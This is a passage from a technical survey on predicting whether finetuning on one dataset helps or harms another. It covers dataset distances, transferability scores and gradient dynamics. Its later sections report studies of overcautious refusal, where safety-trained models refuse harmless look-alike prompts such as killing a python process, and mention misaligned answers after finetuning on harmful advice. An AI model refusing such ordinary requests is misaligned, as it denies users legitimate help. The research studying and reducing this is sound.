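where $p\ge1$ and $W_p$ is the Wasserstein distance with costs raised to the power $p$. The distance between the datasets is the cheapest way to transport all of one to the other at these costs. Approximating each label's cloud by a Gaussian makes the calculation practical for larger datasets. *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) reduces the cost further by projecting the data onto lines, where finding the best transport only requires sorting. Cost and sensitivity to dimension are the drawbacks that *Quantifying Data Similarity Using Cross Learning* (2025) gives for the original method.

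Alvarez-Melis and Fusi's text experiment is good evidence that such a distance can predict harm as well as help. They embedded seven text-classification datasets with BERT, an early language model, and computed the distance between each pair. They then finetuned BERT on all of one dataset, followed by only 100 examples per class of another. The distance correlated strongly with how much the first dataset helped or hurt, compared with training on the small sample of the second alone. In many pairs, the first dataset hurt badly. However, the experiment trained on the datasets in sequence, and the tasks had a handful of fixed labels.

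Free-form answers remove the benefit of using labels. In a typical finetuning set every answer is unique, so each label's cloud is a single point, its prompt. The label term then equals the prompt term, and the full distance is $2^{1/p}$ times the distance between the prompts alone. To compare answers, a developer has to include them in the vectors, for example by using hidden states from the answer tokens.

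### Identical prompts with opposite answers

Suppose that A and B contain the same yes-or-no prompts. A answers yes to half of them and no to the other half, and B gives the opposite answer every time. The prompt distributions are identical, so the classifier divergence is 0, and so are the maximum mean discrepancy and the Wasserstein distance between prompts. But on each prompt any classifier is wrong for exactly one of the datasets, so $\varepsilon_A(h)+\varepsilon_B(h)=1$ for every $h$, and the joint error is 1. The first bound becomes

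$$\varepsilon_A(h)\le\varepsilon_B(h)+0+1,$$

which is true of any error rate whatever. The two datasets could hardly be closer or conflict more, and all the information about the conflict is in $\lambda$.

More surprisingly, the label-aware distance is also 0. It identifies a label only by the inputs that have it, and the prompts to which A answers yes are exactly those to which B answers no. The optimal transport plan therefore matches A's "yes" with B's "no" at distance 0. The method is designed to compare unrelated label sets, so it can't use the labels' names or meanings.

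Vectors that include the answer do separate the two datasets, but the resulting distance doesn't identify the conflict. In the earlier toy example, the insecure program lies 2 units from the secure one and about 4.2 units from the harmful medical advice, so straight-line distance misleads in the same way as the cosine did. (The output error, which sets the direction of each update, would distinguish opposite answers.)

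The argument still fails when the error on B is low. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the choice of representation creates the conflict. B's inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0, with the answer 1 above −1/2, and A's are spread evenly from 1 to 2, with the answer 1 below 3/2. A classifier that answers 1 between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere, is right on both. The representation adds 1 to every input of B and subtracts 1 from every input of A. Both datasets then fill the interval from 0 to 1, and their answers are opposite at every point. For example, the point 0.3 comes from −0.7 in B, where the answer is 0, and from 1.3 in A, where it is 1.

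Before the shift, the divergence for classifiers that pick out an interval is 2, its maximum, and the joint error is 0. After the shift, the divergence is 0 and the joint error is 1. For a classifier with no errors on B, the bound on A's error is 1 in both cases, although a single classifier can be perfect on both datasets only before the shift. Datasets may therefore be close in a representation only because the representation has discarded what distinguishes them.

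Zhao and colleagues also observed a similar effect in experiments. They trained networks to recognise digits in one collection of images while making the representations of a second collection indistinguishable from those of the first. Accuracy on the second collection rose within the first ten iterations, then gradually fell, even as accuracy on the first kept improving. They attribute the fall to each digit appearing at different rates in the two collections.

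Their alternative bound replaces $\lambda$ with the rate at which the two datasets' correct answers disagree, measured on whichever dataset gives the lower rate. This rate is easier to estimate than $\lambda$, because training a model on A alone and testing it on B gives a rough value without any training on the mixture. When the datasets have opposite answers, the rate is correctly 1. But it can overstate a conflict. In the unshifted example it is 1/2, because A's rule gives wrong answers to half of B's inputs, even though one classifier fits both datasets.

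### Bounds for finetuned language models

The same difficulty appears in a recent theorem about choosing finetuning data (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026, *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*). The theorem bounds a model's loss on a test set by its training loss, the Wasserstein distance from the training examples to a small sample of the target task, the distance from that sample to the test set, and a joint-error term. The distances compare prompts together with their answers, which is an improvement on comparing prompts alone, but the joint-error term remains. The theorem also requires a bounded loss that obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual token loss meets neither condition.

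Their experiments show how much the choice of representation matters. For each of five tasks, they ranked a large pool of instruction examples by distance from the task, divided it into ten bands and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each band. When they used gradients to compute distance, nearer bands consistently gave a lower loss on the task sample. Distances computed from hidden states or a text encoder correlated only weakly or inconsistently with loss, and in some cases the farthest band gave the lowest loss. On four of the five tasks, however, the nearest band by text encoder gave better test performance than the nearest band by gradients, despite a much higher loss.

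Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, address the mixture of task data and safety data directly. A developer often can't obtain the data that originally made a model safe, and uses substitute safety data instead. Let A be the task data, B the substitute and S the original safety data. Write $D(x)$ for the distribution of prompts in each, and $\mu(x)$ for its distribution of answers to prompt $x$. The training objective is

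$$\min_\theta\; L_A(\theta)+\rho\,L_B(\theta),$$

where $\rho$ sets the strength of the safety data. This corresponds to a share of $w=\rho/(1+\rho)$ in a mixture.

Their first theorem concerns the safety gap, the amount by which the model's loss on S exceeds the lowest possible. The gap is at most a sum of four terms, up to constants:

- $1/\rho$, which falls as the safety data gets more weight;
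- the difference between the prompts of B and S;
- the average difference between their answers to S's prompts, measured by total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any set of answers);
- the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between those answers, which is large when S often gives answers that B rarely would.

This supports choosing substitute data that resembles the original. But the theorem can't rank task datasets by how much they would damage safety, because A appears in none of the terms. The proof replaces A's entire influence with a constant divided by $\rho$. That constant may also be large, because it depends on a limit on log probabilities. The assumption as printed sets only an upper limit, which always holds, but the proof also needs a lower limit. Even an answer of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a log probability of about −10.5.

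The second theorem concerns interference, the amount by which the loss on A exceeds its own minimum:

$$G_A\le\rho\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{both}}D_B(x)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mu_B(x)\,\Vert\,\mu_A(x)\big).$$

The sum runs over the prompts that A and B share, and weights each by how strongly the answers disagree. Unlike distances between prompts, it therefore accounts for opposite answers to the same prompt. Suppose A and B share one prompt, and A's answers comply 90% of the time while B's comply 10% of the time. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 1.76, so with $\rho=0.5$ the bound on the extra loss is 0.88. The best model for this objective complies 63% of the time, and its actual extra loss is 0.19. If A always complies and B always refuses, the bound is infinite, while the actual extra loss is only $\log(1+\rho)\approx0.41$. In both cases the bound correctly indicates a conflict but greatly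 overstates the extra loss.

If A and B share no prompts, the sum is zero and the theorem rules out interference. The proof compares the trained model with an ideal one that gives A's answers to A's prompts and B's answers to all others. The stated assumption is only that the model can represent each dataset's answers separately, but the proof requires a single set of weights that produces both, and it requires training to find the exact minimum. A small adapter trained for a few passes through the data may meet neither condition. The theorem therefore excludes, by assumption, any interference that arises because different prompts use the same features.

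Chen and colleagues tested both results on Llama-2-7B. They first trained the model on 20,000 examples from Orca, a collection of general instructions with answers from GPT-4, which they treated as the original alignment data. The two candidate substitutes used identical prompts, one with answers from GPT-4 and the other with answers from an older OpenAI model. The GPT-4 answers kept the loss on Orca lower at every positive $\rho$, which fits the first theorem well, since only the answers differed.

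The evidence for the second theorem is weaker. With Orca as the safety data, a dataset of code edits interfered least, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its small overlap with Orca's prompts. But the theorem counts only identical prompts as overlap, so it doesn't explain why merely similar ones would interfere. The task datasets also differed in other ways, such as how easily the model learns them. Most importantly, every "safety" result here is a loss on general instruction data. None of the tests measured whether the model refused harmful requests or gave harmful answers, so they show that finetuning can preserve one dataset's answers while teaching another's, but not that it preserves safety.

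### What an upper bound can rule out

An upper bound can't forecast harm because the true value may be anywhere below it. If the bound on A's error is 80%, the error may still be zero. Likewise, of two candidate datasets, the one with the higher bound may do less damage. Chen and colleagues describe less overlap as provably better, but they proved only that it improves the worst case.

Better estimates of the distance wouldn't help much, because most of the uncertainty is in the joint error. A developer has the answers for both datasets and could in principle measure the joint error, but that requires finding the best single model for A and B together, which is the training run the forecast was supposed to replace. Fitting a small classifier to frozen hidden states takes less compute, but it gives the joint error only for small classifiers.

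A lower bound on error could forecast harm, and Zhao and colleagues prove one:

$$\varepsilon_A(h)+\varepsilon_B(h)\ge\tfrac12\big(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_A,Y_B)-d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Z_A,Z_B)\big)^2,$$

provided the first distance is at least as large as the second. Here $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 to 1, $Y$ is the distribution of answers and $Z$ that of representations. If the prompts are identical and the answer is yes 90% of the time in A but 10% in B, every model must have a joint error of at least 0.27. This is a real forecast of conflict, though a cautious one, since the datasets must disagree on at least 80% of the prompts. But when both datasets answer yes half the time, the lower bound is 0 even if every answer is opposite. Zhao and colleagues point out that it is trivial in their own example for this reason.

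Upper bounds are more useful for excluding large effects. In the bound for mixtures, half the divergence is at most 1, and the joint error is also at most 1 if $\mathcal{H}$ contains the inverse of each classifier. A 5% share of B can therefore add at most 20 percentage points of error on A's task, apart from the sampling allowance. This limit applies only to prompts like A's, but Kaczér and colleagues' benign data had its large effect on general questions, which A did not cover.

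For those general questions, the first bound can guarantee protection. The source is B, and the target is the test prompts, with a harmless reply as the correct answer. The bound holds for any model, including one that has also trained on harmful data. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 2% of B's prompts, half the divergence between B and the test prompts is 0.05, and their joint error is 0.01. Then the model gives harmful answers to at most 8% of the test prompts. If training on A alone led to 20%, B has lowered the rate by at least 12 percentage points, however far apart A and B are.

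Such a guarantee requires the divergence to be small for the classifiers the model could implement, and a language model can implement very many. If it can tell the test prompts from B's by their format or a single phrase, it could answer B's prompts harmlessly and the test prompts harmfully. The divergence is then close to 2, and there is no guarantee.

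## Transferability scores and what they measure

Most of the uncertainty in the domain adaptation bounds is about how well a single model can fit particular answers, and measuring that seems to require training. Transferability scores estimate something similar with little computation. Researchers built them for developers who have one labelled dataset and many pretrained models, and want to know which model will do best after finetuning. In *LogME* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2021), finetuning one language model on one dataset took about 28 hours, including the search for good settings, while computing the score for it took 19 minutes.

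### Scores built from label counts

The oldest of these scores uses only labels. Tran, Nguyen and Hassner (2019), in *Transferability and Hardness of Supervised Classification Tasks*, consider a set of inputs that all carry two labels, such as photographs of faces labelled both by identity and by whether the person is smiling. Call the label for the source task $z$ and the label for the target task $y$, and let $\hat P$ be the observed frequencies. The conditional entropy

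$$H(Y\mid Z)=-\sum_{y,z}\hat P(y,z)\log\frac{\hat P(y,z)}{\hat P(z)}$$

measures how uncertain $y$ remains once $z$ is known. The score is its negative, so the best possible value is 0, which occurs when the source label always determines the target label.

The score is useful because it limits how badly transfer can go. Suppose a developer trains a model on the source labels, freezes the part that turns inputs into vectors, and retrains only the final classifier on the target labels. If $\ell$ is the average log probability of the correct label, then

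$$\ell_{\text{target}}\ge\ell_{\text{source}}-H(Y\mid Z).$$

To prove this, we convert the source model's probabilities for each $z$ into probabilities for $y$ using the observed frequencies $\hat P(y\mid z)$. The probability of the correct target label is then a sum over source labels, so it is at least the term for the true source label. The average logarithm of that term is the right-hand side. The best retrained classifier does at least as well as this conversion, provided the conversion is among the classifiers allowed.

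LEEP, short for log expected empirical prediction, removes the need for two labels on every input. Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, need only a trained source classifier $\theta$ and $n$ labelled target examples. They run the classifier on each target input $x_i$ and record $\theta(x_i)_z$, its probability for each source class $z$. These classes may have nothing to do with the target. They then estimate how often each target label goes with each source class:

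$$\hat P(y,z)=\frac1n\sum_{i:\,y_i=y}\theta(x_i)_z,\qquad \hat P(y\mid z)=\frac{\hat P(y,z)}{\sum_{y'}\hat P(y',z)}.$$

The score is the average log probability of the correct labels when one predicts them through this table:

$$T(\theta,D)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Big(\sum_z\hat P(y_i\mid z)\,\theta(x_i)_z\Big).$$

It is never above 0, and values nearer 0 suggest better transfer.

For example, take four target items. Two have label $a$ and source-class probabilities (0.9, 0.1), and two have label $b$ and probabilities (0.2, 0.8). The table comes out as follows:

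| | Source class 1 | Source class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $\hat P(a\mid z)$ | 0.818 | 0.111 |
| $\hat P(b\mid z)$ | 0.182 | 0.889 |

An item with label $a$ gets a probability of $0.9\times0.818+0.1\times0.111\approx0.75$ for its correct label. An item with label $b$ gets $0.2\times0.182+0.8\times0.889$, which is also about 0.75. The score is therefore about $\ln0.75$, or −0.29. Guessing between two equally common labels would give −0.69.

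This table isn't the one that predicts the labels best. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *PACTran* that LEEP has this weakness in general. In the example, matching class 1 with $a$ and class 2 with $b$ would give the correct labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, for an average log probability of −0.16. The example also contradicts a lower bound that Nguyen and colleagues state for LEEP, which is the sum of the negative conditional entropy and the average log probability of each item's most likely source class. That sum is −0.16 here, above the LEEP score of −0.29. The bound holds if LEEP and the negative conditional entropy use the same frequency table.

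### Swapping the labels

If the first two items instead get label $b$ and the other two get label $a$, the rows of the table swap, but each correct label still gets a probability of about 0.75 and the score is still −0.29. LEEP refits the link between source classes and target labels every time, so reversing all the labels doesn't change the score. The same is true of negative conditional entropy. Tran and colleagues give a one-to-one mapping between labels, which is what a reversal is, as their example of the easiest transfer.

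This is the right behaviour for choosing a pretrained model, because the names of target classes are arbitrary and the developer usually adds a new final layer that can learn any link between features and labels.

LEEP doesn't measure whether the source classifier's predictions agree with the target labels, which is the most important fact for predicting counteraction. Suppose the source classifier was trained on dataset B to choose between "refuse" and "comply", and dataset A uses the same two labels. The classifier favors A's label on all four items before the swap and the opposite label after it. Without refitting, the classifier's loss on A rises from 0.16 to 1.96, while LEEP doesn't change. A language model trained on a mixture of the datasets must express both datasets' answers in the same output tokens, so no new layer can resolve the conflict on identical prompts.

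### LogME and PACTran

LogME uses vectors from the pretrained model instead of source classes, so it also works for models that never learned to classify. You and colleagues assume that each label $y_i$ is a weighted sum of the features of example $i$, plus noise. Choosing the single best set of weights $w$ would overfit, so they average over all possible weights:

$$p(y\mid F)=\int p(y\mid F,w)\,p(w)\,dw,$$

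where $F$ holds the features and $p(w)$ is a Gaussian centred on zero. They choose the width of that Gaussian and the amount of noise to make this quantity, called the evidence, as large as possible. The score is the logarithm of the evidence divided by the number of examples. When the target has several classes, they make one column of labels per class, with 1 for members and 0 for all other items, and average the scores of the columns.

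LogME therefore can't detect reversed labels either, because swapping two classes swaps two columns and leaves their average unchanged. Numerical labels have the same problem. Suppose $y$ records how harmful an answer is, from −1 to 1, and a second dataset reverses every sign. The weights that fit the second dataset are those that fit the first with their signs reversed. The Gaussian prior gives both sets of weights the same probability, so the evidence is identical.

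PACTran comes from a bound on the error of a new final classifier. If $P$ is a distribution over classifiers chosen before seeing the target data $S$, and $Q$ is the distribution after training, the score is

$$\min_Q\;\hat L(Q,S)+\frac1\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\Vert\,P),$$

the average loss on $S$ plus a penalty for moving far from $P$, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Lower is better. Ding and colleagues use the ordinary classification loss, which they consider better founded than the squared error behind LogME, and derive versions with Dirichlet, gamma and Gaussian choices of $P$. The Gaussian version treats the weights of every class alike, so swapping two labels again changes nothing.

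Later work on classification keeps the same aim. *Occam's model* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) defines transferability as how easily training can make a model's representations separate the target classes. How easily two classes can be separated does not depend on which one is called harmful.

### Task embeddings

A task embedding represents a whole dataset as one vector, which allows a comparison between two training sets. Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, built two kinds for 33 language datasets. Their text embedding averages the vectors that BERT assigns to the inputs and ignores the labels. For the other kind, they first finetuned BERT on the dataset and then averaged the squared gradient for each weight $\theta_j$:

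$$F_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\partial\log P_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{\partial\theta_j}\right)^2.$$

The diagonal of the empirical Fisher information matrix contains the average squared gradient for each weight, and it indicates which weights matter most for the task. Because squaring removes the sign, two datasets that push a weight equally hard in opposite directions get the same entry for that weight.

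Vu and colleagues ranked source datasets by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the target's, and checked the ranking by finetuning on each source and then the target. With all the training data available, the best of 32 sources for a classification target had an average rank of 6.2 with embeddings built from squared gradients, 8.5 when sources were ranked by size alone, and 13.1 with text embeddings. Gradients evidently carry information about a task that the text of its inputs doesn't, though the text embeddings also did worse than ranking by size.

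They measured each source's effect against BERT finetuned on the target alone, so their results can show harm. The cosine can't be used to predict harm because it only ranks the sources, with no threshold separating helpful from harmful ones, and even the top source may be harmful. For 5 of 11 question-answering targets with at most 1,000 training examples, none of the word-tagging datasets helped, but a ranking of those datasets would still put one of them first.

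### How reliably the scores choose models

The main early evidence on language models comes from *Evidence > Intuition* (Bassignana, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2022), which used LogME to rank seven BERT-generation models, each with a classifier added on top, on ten tasks. LogME correlated positively with final performance in 30 of 32 settings. The paper also reports that the higher-scoring of two models was the better choice 71% of the time, but this figure is derived from a rank correlation that only 20 of the 32 settings exceeded. LEEP gave low correlations in preliminary tests. Twelve researchers who ranked the same models from experience performed less consistently than LogME.

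LogME predicted performance less well when the whole model was finetuned. When Bassignana and colleagues trained only the added classifier, LogME's correlation with performance was above 0.95 on five tasks in one set of six classification tasks. After full finetuning, they reported only that it was above 0.6 on five of the six. They attribute the drop to LogME using the original features while the finetuned model uses new ones. This counts against the premise that measurements made before training still hold afterwards, although the correlations mostly stayed positive.

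The ranking of the scores changes with the experimental setup. *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* (Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues, 2022) compared them on images in 715,000 experiments, varying the pool of models, the target dataset and the measure of success. LogME was best in 56% of the experiments on choosing a source dataset for labelling the regions of an image, while N-LEEP, a variant of LEEP that replaces source classes with clusters of feature vectors, was best in only 4%. For choosing a network design for image classification, N-LEEP was best in 73% and LogME in 17%. When the target tasks had different numbers of classes, the number of classes predicted performance almost as well as the best score did, so a high correlation in such a test is weak evidence that a score measures transfer.

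Transferability scores also depend on which target examples are used to compute them. *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging* (Claßen, Sourget and colleagues, 2026) used breast ultrasound as the target and drew five samples, each with 5% of the training images, or about 27. LogME ranked a model trained on blood cells first for four samples and last for the fifth. The small samples explain some of this variation, because the model's rank after actual finetuning also moved between third and tenth as the training data changed. But the scores agreed poorly with finetuning results even when both used the full training sets. Claßen and colleagues also observe that current scores assume that using a source always improves on training with the target alone, so the scores don't detect negative transfer.

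### Estimators for generative models

Several recent methods drop the fixed set of classes. LensLLM chooses among language models for tasks such as summarisation by training each on small samples and extrapolating. Its curve for the test loss after $n$ examples is

$$L(n)=\frac{c}{F+n^\beta}+E,$$

where $F$ comes from the model's gradients, $E$ is the loss with unlimited data, and $c$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LENSLLM*, report correlations of up to 0.86 with actual performance on Gigaword, a summarisation dataset, and savings of up to 88.5% of the computation of full finetuning. This is good evidence that early training predicts later training on the same dataset. It doesn't address what that dataset does to any other behaviour.

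The SAE-based transferability score predicts how strongly finetuning will affect a given subject. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, compute it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, few active at once and most tied to a recognisable concept. To predict which features finetuning will change, they put worked answers from the training set into the model's prompt and select the 100 features that change most. For a set of 817 maths problems, 57 of these were also among the 100 that finetuning changed most. They then put worked examples from a test subject into the prompt and add up the squared changes in the selected features. A large total means finetuning should affect that subject strongly.

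The totals correlated above 0.7 with the size of the actual accuracy changes in three models trained on maths, and in one of those models when it was trained on code or health data. That is encouraging, but for the maths tests Zhang and colleagues selected the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which tends to raise a correlation. The correlation was low for reinforcement learning because worked answers poorly predicted which features would change.

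The score also predicts only the size of a change in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues chose not to forecast direction because maths training lowered accuracy in almost every subject. The score is a sum of squares, so it is never negative and can't show that, in Qwen2.5-7B, engineering fell by 9.8% while biology rose by 1.53%.

The score can still help a developer decide which subjects need protection, as a small mixture experiment shows. Zhang and colleagues added 220 engineering and law questions to the maths data, paired with the model's own earlier answers. Giving engineering a larger share of the 220 substantially improved engineering accuracy, while giving law a larger share helped law very little. Maths training had damaged engineering most, and law was among the least affected subjects. The experiment did not test which of several candidate datasets would protect best, because the added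 data came from the damaged subjects themselves.

The best forecasts of direction come from a method that trains the model a little. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, run four short, standard training episodes from the same starting model and record how each changes five capabilities. To forecast the effects of another kind of training, they combine the four measured responses, using weights learned from other model families. They justify the extra runs by arguing that if two models have equal benchmark scores but respond differently to training, any forecast from the scores alone must be wrong for at least one of them, by at least half the difference between their responses.

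They fixed their predictions for GLM-4-9B before looking at its results. The predictions' mean squared error was 78.3% lower than that of a forecast based on current capabilities. Balanced accuracy on whether a capability would rise or fall went from 0.37 to 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5. However, the forecasts for science had the wrong sign for all 27 versions of the model tested. On a second unseen model, Granite-3.1-8B, accuracy on direction was 0.66. The method forecasts harm as well as help, but it relies on measured responses to training rather than the geometry of the untrained model.

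### What a forecast of counteraction would need

None of these methods predicts how much a given behaviour would differ between a starting model trained on dataset A alone and the same model trained on both A and B.

| Method | A second training set | A baseline that allows harm | Free-text behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative conditional entropy | As source, then target | No | No |
| LEEP, LogME, PACTran | No | No | No |
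| Task embeddings | As source, then target | No, only a ranking | No |
| LensLLM | No | No | Loss on reference answers |
| SAE-based score | No | Size of change only | No |
| Four-episode method | No | Yes | No, capability scores |

A developer could account for the second training set by computing a score on the two datasets pooled together. In the worked example, pooling the four items with four label-reversed copies makes both labels equally common in each source class, and LEEP falls from −0.29 to −0.69, the value for guessing. If the copies keep their original labels, LEEP stays at −0.29. The pooled score therefore detects a conflict that scoring each dataset separately would miss. Like a joint error estimated on frozen features, though, it doesn't show what finetuning the whole model would do.

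LEEP is harder to apply to free text. If every answer in the dataset is different and counts as its own label, then $\hat P(y_i\mid z)$ is just $\theta(x_i)_z$ divided by the sum of $\theta(x_j)_z$ over all the prompts. This doesn't depend on what the answers say, so LEEP gives harmful and harmless replies to the same prompts the same score. A judge model could first sort the answers into a few classes, but then the score would measure how well the features predict the judge's labels. It still wouldn't cover behaviour outside the training data, such as the misaligned answers to general questions that follow finetuning on harmful legal advice.

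A developer could build a baseline that can predict harm by forecasting the result of training on A and the result of training on the mixture, then subtracting the first from the second. TuneAhead (Liu et al., 2026) might work for this, because it predicts a model's final score from a description of the dataset and a short trial run. But the difference is useful only if both forecasts are accurate enough. If each has an independent error of about 5 percentage points, the difference has an error of about 7, which is enough to hide the 5-point dilution in the earlier invented example and could reverse the sign of a small effect.

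## Why similarity does not fix the sign of an effect, and how far gradients do

Distances between prompts don't show whether their answers are opposite, and transferability scores stay the same when every label is reversed. Calculating the effect of one training step helps explain both failures. Similarity governs how strongly training on one example affects another, but whether that effect helps or harms depends mainly on the answers.

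### One training step on another dataset

Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the losses on datasets A and B at the current weights $\theta$. A gradient descent step on B moves the weights to $\theta-\eta g_B$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If the step is small, the loss on A changes by

$$L_A(\theta-\eta g_B)-L_A(\theta)\approx-\eta\,g_A\cdot g_B.$$

When the inner product is positive, training on B also lowers the loss on A. When it is negative, training on B raises it.

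For the model's last layer, the inner product splits neatly into two factors. This layer multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get a score for every token, and then turns the scores into probabilities $p$. Let $y$ be the vector with a 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The gradient with respect to $W$ is $(p-y)h^\top$, and $e=p-y$ is the output error. For one prediction from each dataset, therefore,

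$$g_A\cdot g_B=(h_A\cdot h_B)\,(e_A\cdot e_B).$$

Suppose the model has only two options, complying and refusing, and gives each a probability of 0.5. The output error is $(-0.5,\,0.5)$ if the training answer complies and $(0.5,\,-0.5)$ if it refuses. The product of the errors is 0.5 when A and B have the same answer and −0.5 when they have opposite answers, which gives these inner products:

| Hidden-state product | Same answer | Opposite answers |
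|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| 0.1 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

With a hidden-state product of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, one step on B takes the loss on A from 0.693 to 0.649 if the answers agree, and to 0.739 if they oppose each other. Similarity sets the size of the effect and the answers set its sign. (A negative hidden-state product would reverse both signs.)

Different answers don't always conflict when the vocabulary has more than two tokens, as real ones do. Suppose a model starts its reply with "I" 80% of the time, "Sure" 10% and "Sorry" 10%. A's answer starts with "Sure" and B's with "Sorry". The output errors are $(0.8,\,-0.9,\,0.1)$ and $(0.8,\,0.1,\,-0.9)$, and their dot product is +0.46. A step on B lowers the loss on A, because both datasets make "I" less likely. Once the probability of "I" has fallen to zero and the other two words have probabilities of 0.5 each, the dot product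 is −0.5, and a step on B raises the loss on A. The sign therefore depends on the model's current predictions as well as on the answers.

### The same calculation for the whole model

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse how training on one example changes a language model's predictions on others. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) derives their decomposition step by step. For a single predicted token, a step on B's example $x_B$ changes the log probabilities for A's example $x_A$ by

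$$\Delta\log p(x_A)\approx-\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x_A)\,K(x_A,x_B)\,e_B.$$

The matrix $\mathcal{A}=I-\mathbf{1}p^\top$ keeps the probabilities summing to 1. The matrix $K$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, contains the inner products between the gradients of the token scores on the two examples. It therefore measures similarity as the model's weights see it. The entry for A's correct token gives the change in A's loss:

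$$\Delta L_A\approx-\eta\,e_A^\top K(x_A,x_B)\,e_B.$$

In the last layer, $K$ is the hidden-state product times the identity matrix, so this reduces to the earlier result. Across the whole model, $K$ can also link a rise in one token's score to changes in other tokens' scores, so it can affect the sign too. Size and sign separate exactly only in the last layer. Ren and Sutherland summarise the strength of $K$ by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This norm is never negative, so it can't show whether an effect helps or harms.

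An experiment on handwritten digits shows that similarity can cause harm. After one training step on an image of a 4, the network gave a higher probability of "4" to an image of a 9, but its prediction for a 0 hardly changed. A 4 and a 9 interfere because they look alike but have different labels.

The thesis also tracks effects over longer training in language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The models trained on 5,000 prompts with preferred answers, and for 500 of those prompts the thesis measured the probability of other possible answers. Rephrased versions of the training answer first became more likely, then less likely. This happens because training on the correct answer also raises the probability of similar answers, but probabilities must sum to 1, which lowers the probability of every other answer. As the model learns the correct answer, its output error shrinks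 and the upward effect weakens until the downward effect is stronger. Scrambled versions of the answer, which are much less similar to it, became less likely from the start.

### Refusals that spread to harmless prompts

The worked example closely resembles a common side effect of safety training, in which models learn to refuse harmless prompts that look harmful, such as "How to kill a python process". In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this effect in three models they had finetuned on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Qwen2.5-7B gave safe responses to 95% of harmful prompts, but it complied with only 66% of the harmless look-alikes on the XSTest test and 34% of those on OR-Bench.

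Lu and colleagues estimated the norm of $K$ using samples of 25 prompts of each kind. The norm was particularly high between harmful prompts and their look-alikes, and it stayed roughly stable throughout training. A refusal learned on a harmful prompt should therefore carry over to a look-alike, where the model should comply.

They then tested whether reducing the similarity would help. Before the safety training, they added a stage that pushed the hidden states of harmful prompts and look-alikes apart at a middle layer, which substantially reduced the norm of $K$ between the two groups. After the same safety training, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 93% of the XSTest look-alikes and 71% of those in OR-Bench, while the share of safe responses was almost unchanged at 94%. The OR-Bench result is more convincing because the added stage had used the XSTest prompts. This is good evidence that similarity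 controls how far refusals spread, but the added stage also taught the model which prompts were harmful, which may explain part of the result.

Lu and colleagues' theorem connects this result to representation geometry. Under assumptions that include frozen later layers and nearly linear behaviour, the norm of $K$ can't exceed a weighted inner product of the two prompts' hidden states plus a small remainder. Hidden states that are dissimilar by this measure therefore rule out a large effect in either direction. Similar hidden states permit a large effect but don't guarantee one, and the theorem doesn't determine its sign.

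Another of their comparisons shows that the one-step account is incomplete. They mixed XSTest look-alikes into the safety data without first separating the hidden states. Since the look-alikes resemble harmful prompts but require the opposite answer, this should weaken refusals of harmful prompts. Safe responses stayed at 95% in Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 93% to 91% in Llama-3-8B and rose from 72% to 77% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Compliance with look-alikes improved, but in Qwen2.5-7B only to 74% on XSTest and 53% on OR-Bench. The added data may have had a limited effect in both directions because XSTest has only 250 such prompts, against 1,000 refusals. Over several passes through the data, a model can also learn to tell the prompts apart, which a calculation at the starting weights can't account for.

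### Hidden states that already include the answer

One could object that similarity and answers are less separate than this suggests. Hidden states at answer tokens also reflect the answer so far, and for language models, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* computes $K$ from the prompt and answer together. Opposite answers should then have different representations, so a forecast based on those representations would already take the answers into account.

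The objection fails at the token where the answers diverge. A language model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so if A answers a prompt with "Sure" and B answers the same prompt with "Sorry", the model predicts both words from the same hidden state. The similarity is as high as it can be, but the hidden state contains no information about the conflict, which is entirely in the output errors. The conflict is sharpest at this token. At later positions the hidden states follow different opening words, so they are less similar and the two examples probably affect each other less. This matters especially for refusals because, according to earlier work that Lu and colleagues cite, the first token largely determines whether a reply is safe.

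Hidden states averaged over whole answers can separate the two datasets, but, as with the toy programs earlier, distance alone doesn't show whether they conflict. To find the sign of the effect, a developer also needs to know which way the hidden states move as the behaviour becomes more common. Measuring that requires examples of the behaviour and gives a behaviour direction rather than a similarity score.

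If a finetuning set contains opposite answers to the same prompt, and those are the only two options, their total gradients cancel when the model's probabilities match the proportions of the two answers. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, found that models still got an average of 15.3% of their training examples wrong after training converged. They list inconsistent answers within the dataset as one of five causes.

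### Exact results from linear models

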